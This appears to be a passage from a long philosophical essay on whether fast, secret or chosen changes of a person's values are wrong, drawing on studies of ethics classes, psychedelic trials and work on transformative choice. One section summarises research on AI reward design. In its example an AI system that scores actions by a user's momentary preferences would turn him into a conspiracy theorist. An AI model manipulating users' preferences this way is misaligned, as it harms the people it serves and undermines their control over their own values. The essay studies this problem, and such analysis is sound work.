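Liberti's doctoral thesis, *On Radical Moral Change*, separates three questions about such a change: whether the person pursues it or receives it, whether she experiences it as abrupt or gradual, and whether it affects her core values or peripheral ones. The thesis also discusses the philosopher Kristján Kristjánsson, who writes about "epiphanic" moral conversions. Kristjánsson accepts that a swift turning point may follow a long preparation that is visible only in hindsight. He also counts a change as an epiphanic moral conversion only if it is an improvement. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes sudden conversions to cruelty, so his examples can't show that sudden changes tend to be good.

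How fast a change looks depends on which stretch of time is measured, and the cases above contain several.

| | Before | Turning point | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stoic sage | Years of training | An instant, perhaps unnoticed | The same conduct, with full understanding |
| Kant's reformer | Any past at all | One undivided decision | A lifetime of effort |
| Tolstoy's hunter | Years of fading faith | One remark | He never prays again |
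| The man at the debate | Perhaps years of private doubt | An evening | Old reactions may linger |

The objections to fast change also concern different periods of time. If the worry is that a person loses too many of his links to his past, the relevant speed is how quickly those links go. The hunter lost his faith slowly, and the evening in the barn removed little more than a habit. If the worry is that he has no chance to stop the change, the relevant period is the time between his noticing it and its being complete. The hunter had no such time, even though the process took years. Whether he changed fast or slowly therefore depends on the period considered, and anyone who objects to the speed of a change should say which period they mean.

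### An argument in one class

Arguments can also change people quickly. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned half of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of eating meat and the other half, as a control group, to study charitable giving. Each student read an article, optionally watched a short video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. The students then answered questions about their opinions, and the researchers obtained campus food receipts for 495 of them.

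| | Meat ethics | Charitable giving |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases containing meat, before | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases containing meat, after | 45% | 52% |
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |

The purchases counted here are those of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports no evidence that meat-eating rose again during the two months of monitoring. A second measure, which used food vouchers, failed because too few students redeemed them.

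The two results are consistent. The class seems to have persuaded about 14 percent of the students. If they had all bought meat at the average rate and then stopped completely, purchases would have fallen from 52 percent to about 45 percent. The fall would have been about the same if half the students had cut down by about a quarter, so we can't tell from the figures whether a few people changed a lot or many changed a little.

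They don't show that anyone's values changed either. A student who had always cared about suffering might only have learned what happens on factory farms. The researchers also could not tell which part of the teaching had worked. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read an article by James Rachels and take part in a discussion, and showed half of them footage from factory farms as well. The proportion who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the footage made no detectable difference to this. That suggests the argument was enough to change opinions, though the footage may have had some extra effect on what students bought.

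Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that the team chose meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable. That made those attitudes easy to change, and an hour's discussion would probably have much less effect on a lifelong racist's views. Still, hardly anyone would say that the students who gave up meat were wronged because they changed their minds in a week. They heard reasons, which they could dispute or ignore.

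### Psychedelic sessions

Psychedelic drugs can change a person suddenly without any argument. The effects of a dose of psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, last about six hours. In a 2006 trial, Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University gave volunteers psilocybin in one session and a stimulant in another. Two months later, two-thirds ranked the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives.

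A trial published in 2025 came closer to measuring a change in values, which is different from finding an experience meaningful. Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin twice to fewer than thirty clergy from several religions. Some took it straight away and the others waited six months. Those who had taken it reported greater improvements in their religious practice, their attitude to their religion and their effectiveness as leaders than those still waiting. However, everyone knew who had taken the drug, the volunteers were rating themselves, and people who sign up for such a study probably hope that it will change them. Johns Hopkins also found serious lapses in how the researchers ran the trial, including a funder's unapproved contact with participants.

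A trial in patients with depression allows a rough comparison of speeds. One group had two psilocybin sessions and the other took an ordinary antidepressant every day for six weeks. Both received psychological support. Brandon Weiss and colleagues compared the patients' personalities in 2023 and found that both groups had become less neurotic, with no compelling differences between them except perhaps in the tendency to become absorbed in experiences. This isn't a clean test of speed, because the drugs differed as well as the timing, and personality is broader than values. But the comparison gives no sign that the faster treatment changed people in a more alarming way.

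William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that doctors should use a fuller consent process for psychedelics than for other psychiatric drugs, and warn patients that their personality and outlook might change. A deeper worry about consent comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach a person things she could not have learned otherwise and also change what she cares about. She can't weigh such an experience beforehand, because she doesn't know what it will be like or which values to judge it by. Brent Kious replied in 2024 that patients could consent to psychedelic experiences even if they were transformative in this sense, and that there is little evidence that they are.

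Kious seems right about consent in general. People agree to have children on much the same terms, and a patient can at least learn how earlier patients fared and how many regretted it. Suggestibility is a more specific danger. In a small 2015 study, LSD made volunteers more suggestible. A patient who agrees to a change in outlook has not thereby agreed to adopt her therapist's, and once she has taken the drug she cannot withdraw for several hours.

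### Whether caring has to be learned

The American philosopher Agnes Callard gives a reason to doubt that some values could come from a pill or a single session. *Proleptic Reasons*, a chapter she later developed in her book *Aspiration* (2018), discusses someone who wants to appreciate classical music but doesn't yet. This person can't fully see why the music is worth caring about, since that is what she is trying to learn. Her reason for going to a concert is "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a value she only partly grasps. She knows her present appreciation is defective, and she works to improve it.

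In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard contrasts this woman with two other people. One acquires skills or habits that serve values he already has, and the other gets new values from somebody else. The aspirant acquires new values by her own work, which takes time because valuing music involves knowing particular pieces, hearing what a composer is doing, and being disappointed by a careless performance. A drug might make her enjoy the sound of a string quartet overnight, but it would not teach her to follow one.

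Even a sudden decision is usually part of a longer effort. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason discusses Callard's example of people who decide to become parents. They fantasize about it, spend time with other people's children, and hesitate. They may remember one moment when they agreed to go ahead, but on Callard's view that moment did not give them a parent's values.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants seem to have "only intellectual respect" for what they pursue and no desire for it. Many people come to music with the desire first. A teenager hears a Bach suite by accident, can't stop thinking about it, and spends the next ten years finding out why. Callard could say that the teenager is attracted to the music but doesn't value it yet. If he gives up his Saturdays for it, though, the disagreement starts to look like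 one about the meaning of "value".

Her argument also works better for acquiring a value than for losing one. The racist man doesn't need an education to stop despising people, though he would need one to appreciate the neighbors he has avoided for thirty years. A pill could remove his contempt, and he could then learn to appreciate them himself. Where learning is necessary, it limits how fast a change can happen, but it doesn't make a fast change wrong, just as teaching a music lover quickly doesn't wrong her.

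### Converting and drifting

Callard's aspirant knows roughly what she is trying to become, but many slow changes happen without that knowledge. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thinks the usual theory of rational choice breaks down when a decision will transform the person who makes it, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones.

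Ullmann-Margalit calls it "opting" when someone consciously makes such a decision, aware that she is giving up another life. Ullmann-Margalit places opting between two other ways of being transformed, converting and drifting. A convert changes dramatically and often feels that he had no real alternative. A person who drifts takes a series of small steps that each seem ordinary, and sees only later that together they had the effect of a big decision. A lawyer might take a job at a tobacco company for two years to pay off her loans, accept a promotion, buy a house, and find at fifty that she sincerely believes the critics of smoking are hysterical.

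Values can change slowly through drift as well as through reflection, though people who distrust sudden change tend to picture only reflection. The lawyer has had twenty-five years to object to how her values were changing, but the change was so gradual that on no particular day would she have thought to do so.

Ullmann-Margalit also describes a man who put off having children because he had watched his friends become boring parents. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His change took time and he had predicted it accurately, but that didn't settle whether his choice was rational, because he was now glad of a result his earlier self would have hated.

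## Judging a change by the values it leaves

The man who dreaded becoming a boring parent, and then happily became one, ended up devoted to his child, and there is nothing wrong with that. If he had instead come to enjoy other people's pain over the same years, his happiness would make this worse. So perhaps philosophers are wrong to focus on speed. On what we can call the content view, changing someone's values is wrong when it leaves her with worse values than before, and acceptable when it doesn't, however long the change takes.

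This view fits the six cases better than judging them by speed. The pill, the ten years of reflection and the sudden change of heart all remove the man's racism, so all three are acceptable. The implant and the cruel school both produce cruelty, so both are wrong. The years of therapy are wrong if, as Hand thinks, the ban on homosexual acts is an unjustified moral standard. People who disagree with Hand about the ban will probably disagree about the therapy too. But the view also implies that a doctor who secretly cures a racist does nothing wrong, whether the cure takes a night or ten years, and many people will find that hard to accept.

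### Children and consent

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so greater intelligence and better technology increase the danger of a man-made disaster. For example, one clever fanatic with a homemade virus might kill more people in a month than a good doctor saves in a career. They doubt that traditional moral education will improve people enough to prevent such a disaster. If they are right, whether people have good motives matters much more than how quickly they acquire them.

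Persson and Savulescu, quoted by Specker and colleagues, compare compulsory moral enhancement with "education or fluoride in the water". They argue that it should be compulsory because the people who most need enhancing are the least likely to want it. The philosopher Vojin Rakić replies that compulsion would take away people's freedom to act morally on purpose, so enhancement should be voluntary.

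The comparison with education is a problem for anyone who relies on consent. Young children don't consent to the values they are raised with, so if consent were all that separated good changes from bad ones, raising a child to be kind would be as wrong as raising her to be cruel. Waiting for her to agree later doesn't help, because a child raised to be cruel may also grow up to thank her parents. Even Harris (2010), who opposes Persson and Savulescu in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, counts socialization, education and parental supervision among the few reliable methods of moral enhancement, and all three begin before a child can consent.

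The two upbringings differ most clearly in the values they leave. This doesn't show that consent is unimportant when someone can give it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious woman because it will do her good, but not on a conscious woman who refuses, even if it would do her just as much good.

### Asking the person afterward

The content view needs a standard for judging one set of values worse than another. The standard could come from the person's earlier self, but then a racist who is content with his views can rule out a change that would end his racism. It could instead come from the person's later self, in which case we can ask them after the change whether they are glad of it.

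The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. A nudge passes if it makes the people it influences better off, "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains that this means the judgment they would make if they had plenty of time to reflect, all the relevant evidence, and no biases or errors of reasoning.

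The test works well for a woman who already wants to eat healthily but tends to grab the first thing she sees. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes that it is harder to apply when people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or when the nudge creates the preference they later use to judge it. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein adds that a nudge may reverse a preference, so that people are grateful for something they didn't want before.

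Life-changing experiences make the difficulty worse. Paul and Sunstein accept in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that the test may then give no single answer, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Paul illustrates the problem in *The Transformative Experience* (2014) with vampires who drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. You have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives already have, and they say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. But they are judging it as vampires, and you might be just as glad to have stayed human.

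Changing a person's values thoroughly enough can guarantee that she approves of the change, as it did with Beth. Suppose one surgeon makes a kind woman enjoy cruelty but leaves her conscience intact, and another does the same to a second kind woman but also removes her conscience. The first woman is horrified by what she has become, while the second is delighted. If later approval is the test, only the first surgeon has done wrong, although the second has done more damage. Giving the second woman all the evidence and perfect reasoning need not help, because she may still enjoy cruelty and use both to pursue it.

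Later approval can be a poor guide even without manipulation. Pettigrew adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which a woman called Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had waited, because waiting would have given her a different child. The fact that she will love this child is a bad reason not to wait, even though her love isn't a mistake.

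Requiring the person's approval both before and after the change would stop the second surgeon, since the kind woman would have refused, but it still isn't enough. Pettigrew describes a man who slightly prefers becoming a parent to remaining childless, and thinks either life would be very good. If he adopts, he will still prefer parenthood, but he will think much less of his life as a whole. So he favors adopting at both times, even though he would do better not to.

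### A vote among selves

Pettigrew thinks both selves should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he says that a person facing such a decision should see himself as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing for them all. The person must give some weight to future selves, because they will live with the result, and may also owe some to past selves who made sacrifices for him. Beyond that, he has a good deal of freedom, and may favor his present self much as people favor their own families.

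In Pettigrew's main example, a man now values a childless life at 12 and a parent's life at 8. If he adopts, he will value the parent's life at 128. Suppose he gives his present self three quarters of the weight and his future self one quarter. Then

value of adopting = (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38

If he doesn't adopt, his values stay the same, so remaining childless is worth 12 and he should adopt. The man who would think less of his life afterward now values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but would later value parenthood at only 12. Adopting is worth (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, which is less than 120, so he should stay childless. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the person's weighted values favor it both before and after.

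This handles the two would-be parents well, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who can make the later self enthusiastic. The first man should adopt as long as his future self has more than one thirtieth of the weight. Suppose Beth's dean wants her to work all the time, and she has the same starting numbers, 12 for her present life and 8 for one of constant work. She distrusts the self the dean would create, so she gives it only 1 percent of the weight. Constant work still wins if the brainwashers can make her value it at more than 408, because (0.99 × 8) + (0.01 × 408) = 12. Beth could put a very low value on any life that someone had brainwashed her into, but if there is no limit to how much her later self can value it, the dean can always make that value high enough to outweigh her low one.

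Pettigrew designed his test for nudges, so the dean would be stretching it by applying it to Beth. Pettigrew also makes an exception that helps in some cases, which is that people don't have to give weight to a self whose values they consider morally abhorrent. The kind woman can therefore ignore the cruel self that the surgeon would create. But a committed Nazi might consider compassion for Jewish people abhorrent, and so ignore the decent man he could become. The exception works properly only if the person applying it is right about which values are abhorrent. It also doesn't settle Beth's case, because we can see that the dean has wronged her without considering her devotion to work abhorrent.

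Some philosophers would appeal instead to an idealized self, who knows all the facts and reasons perfectly. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects to a version of this idea on empirical grounds. Behavioral economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no "purified" preferences underneath their mistakes. The result also depends on which self we idealize. If we start with the kind woman before her operation, we will probably get someone wise and kind, but if we start with her afterward, we may get someone wise and cruel. If every idealized self ended up with the same values, as some philosophers hope, the standard would no longer be specific to her, and we would be asking which values are right.

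### Eight ways to keep score

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discuss the same choice in the design of AI systems. Engineers usually represent what a person wants as a single fixed reward function, a rule that gives every action a score. But people's preferences change, and the system itself may change them. Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward function vary with the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and compare eight ways of deciding which scores should count.

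In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Bob would score the first showing −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one 100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him the theories at every step brings the total to 0 after two steps and above 0 from the third. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

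Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same standard would keep him one, even if he later came to his senses by chance. This standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. By his initial preferences, the system should make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then give every step −10.

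| Standard | Whose scores count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Often makes it worthwhile to change him into someone easier to please |
| Final | Those of the self he ends up with | Ignores every objection he had earlier |
| Initial | Those of the self he starts with | Can trap him in his old preferences, or satisfy them at his later expense |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping him improve, and can still lead to bad influence |
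| Constrained real-time | His at each moment, provided the system doesn't affect how his preferences develop | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | His at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged | Those of one reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may lead him away from it |
| Unanimity | Those of every self he could become | One dissenting self can block a good change |

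Carroll and colleagues propose the last standard themselves, which lets the system change a person only if every self it could produce would judge the result at least as good as leaving him alone. This prevents the worst abuses, but neither Bob nor a contented racist would ever agree with all his possible selves, so the system could do nothing for either of them. The rule also counts the objections of selves who may never exist. If the system could turn a man into someone who hated music, that possible self's objection could stop it from helping him learn the piano.

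They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look good. Suppose Bob is a racist who avoids his neighbors, and at each step the system introduces him to one. He would give the first meeting −100 and every later one 100. Many people who wanted the system to leave Bob alone in the first story would be glad if it made these introductions. The scores are the same in both stories, so they can't be the reason for the difference.

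A defender of the content view would explain this by saying that the first Bob gets worse and the second gets better. Of the eight standards, the privileged one comes closest to the content view. Carroll and colleagues find nothing wrong with it as long as someone has chosen the right reward function, but they worry about how to choose it for complicated situations. The numbers also don't measure how the influence works. A defender of fair process could say that meeting your neighbors gives you reasons to change your mind, while a stream of conspiracy theories gives you none, or only very bad ones.

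### Sharon and Chloe

If no combination of the person's own opinions can settle the matter, we might look at how her life would actually go, as Hawkins (2019) does in *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*. Hawkins observes that people change both gradually and quickly, but she defines radical change without mentioning pace. She calls a change radical if it alters several of a person's core values, or something deeper, such as personality.

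Hawkins's first example is Sharon, a talented painter who suffers from severe depression. Sharon has come to see the illness as something she must bear to have her talent, and thinks other people's lives lack depth. A medicine would cure her, but it would also change her personality enough that she would give up painting. She would find other work that she liked as much, achieve more at it, and keep the people she loved in her life. Sharon doesn't want the medicine. Hawkins thinks it would still be good for her, because what makes a future good for someone depends on what she and the world will be like then, not on what she wants now.

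Judging a change by the values it leaves risks justifying too much. Hawkins imagines a scientist who offers a woman called Chloe "the magnificent alteration", which would erase her memories, beliefs and values and give her the personality most likely to make her life go well. Chloe is appalled, and Hawkins shares the intuition that it wouldn't be best for her. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* raises a similar problem with a pill that would replace a man's attachments and leave him better off by every measure of subjective well-being. The paper points out that if such measures are all that matter, he should take the pill.

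Hawkins doesn't think that Chloe would cease to exist, and she doubts that anyone could use a theory of the self to condemn Chloe's change without also condemning Sharon's. She looks instead at what Chloe would lose by changing. Someone who has changed radically may need new friends, a new career and new interests, and for a while she will have lost the old ones without having replaced them. Suppose Chloe's present life is worth 5 a year to her and her new life would eventually be worth 8, but she would first spend three years at −2. In each of those three years she would be 7 worse off than if she had stayed as she is, a loss of 21 in all. At a gain of 3 a year, she would need seven more years to make it up. The change might suit a woman of twenty-five, but not one with eight years to live.

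Speed could affect these harms. A woman whose tastes changed slowly might make new friends before she lost interest in the old ones, or she might spend a decade fitting in with neither group. But the harms depend much more on how many of her attachments the change destroys, and that depends on which values change and how central they are. Sharon has less to lose than most people, because she is young and depression is already damaging her work and relationships.

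However, Hawkins writes only about what is good for the person who changes, and deliberately leaves morality aside. A cruel woman with cruel friends might have a very pleasant life. The content view also needs a moral standard to condemn the surgeon who made her cruel. The most promising standard is therefore one that doesn't belong to anyone in particular. Cruelty is worse than kindness because of what it does to people, even if every cruel person disagrees.

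### A button for world peace

Suppose we have the right standard for judging values and apply it correctly. Somebody invents a button that would instantly make everyone in the world oppose war. The new values are better, and the change would save an enormous number of lives. If only the content of the new values matters, the inventor should press the button without asking anyone. But many people would hesitate, even if they were certain it would work.

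Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, explains this by how the change comes about, which she treats as a separate question from whether the new values are good. In her view, a change is more legitimate the more the person determines the process themselves and the more they can still slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard, pressing the button is illegitimate unless everyone has some way to back out.

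In Ammann's examples, three people undergo the same change in values: they all come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos a recommender system keeps offering and is obsessed within a few weeks. Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's as illegitimate, and Finley's as somewhere in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch but the system may exploit compulsive habits. Loving jazz is harmless, so the content view can't easily explain what is wrong with Elsa's change.

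Speed isn't one of Ammann's criteria and matters only to the extent that a fast process leaves less time to correct its course. She judges Daniel's and Finley's changes differently even though they happen at about the same pace. By her criteria, Vera's overnight change, which she chose and could reverse, does much better than Martin's, which came from ten years of secret drops in his coffee.

Even a chosen change can be hard to stop halfway, which one critic of Ammann's proposal compares to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping in the middle is dangerous. A person might sensibly commit herself to such a change if her present self and her idealized self both approved. Ammann sees the appeal of this, but doubts that there is a single idealized self or that anyone could find out what it would approve of. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* takes the stricter view that a treatment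 aimed at someone's moral emotions bypasses her reasoning and makes her a passive recipient, even if she consents. That seems too strict for someone like Douglas's judge, who had already rejected his bias through reasoning.

Ammann admits that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some good changes. She accepts this because she fears that abandoning legitimacy would risk something much worse. In the case of the button, insisting on legitimacy would mean giving up peace.

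### What defenders of content can say

Persson and Savulescu would remind us of the people war kills. They have also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the ones to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they reply to Harris that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the restrictions. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris questions whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the chance to choose to try to be good, though someone facing murder would probably not care whether the machine counted as moral enhancement.

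This is a good argument for stopping atrocities, but a weaker one for the button. The machine would hardly ever interfere with most people, because most people never decide to commit an atrocity, whereas the button would alter everyone, including those who would never have hurt anybody. If protecting victims justifies interference, we should protect them with the method that interferes least.

A defender of the content view could also treat an unfair process as only a warning sign of a bad result. People who change others in secret usually want something from them, and they are often wrong about which values are better. On this view, we should insist on a fair process in practice, although only the result matters in itself. This explains much of the fear of the button, because nobody should trust the person holding it, but it doesn't explain all of it. Suppose the dean had secretly cured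 Ann of overwork, and her new life was better. The dean would have done less harm than he did to Beth, but Ann could still fairly complain that it was her life and he hadn't asked.

Content theorists have a stronger argument when they point out that judging the process leaves the resulting values unjudged. A man might set out to become cruel in the same way that Daniel learned to love jazz. He suspects there is something in it, practices for several weeks, and could stop whenever he liked. His change is as legitimate as Daniel's by Ammann's criteria, and she can consistently call it both legitimate and terrible. But anyone who wants to know whether it should have happened still has to look at the values it left.

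Their strongest reply returns to children, and Ammann names parenting and education as cases on which she still has to test her account. A small child can't determine how her values develop, or correct their course, until somebody has taught her to think for herself. That involves giving her values such as curiosity, honesty about evidence, and a willingness to hear the other side. Her parents can't ask her permission first, and other parents might prefer to teach obedience. Anyone who thinks parents should choose curiosity is judging at least one change of values by the values it leaves. But the reply doesn't justify pressing the button, because most of the people the button would change are adults who can already decide for themselves.
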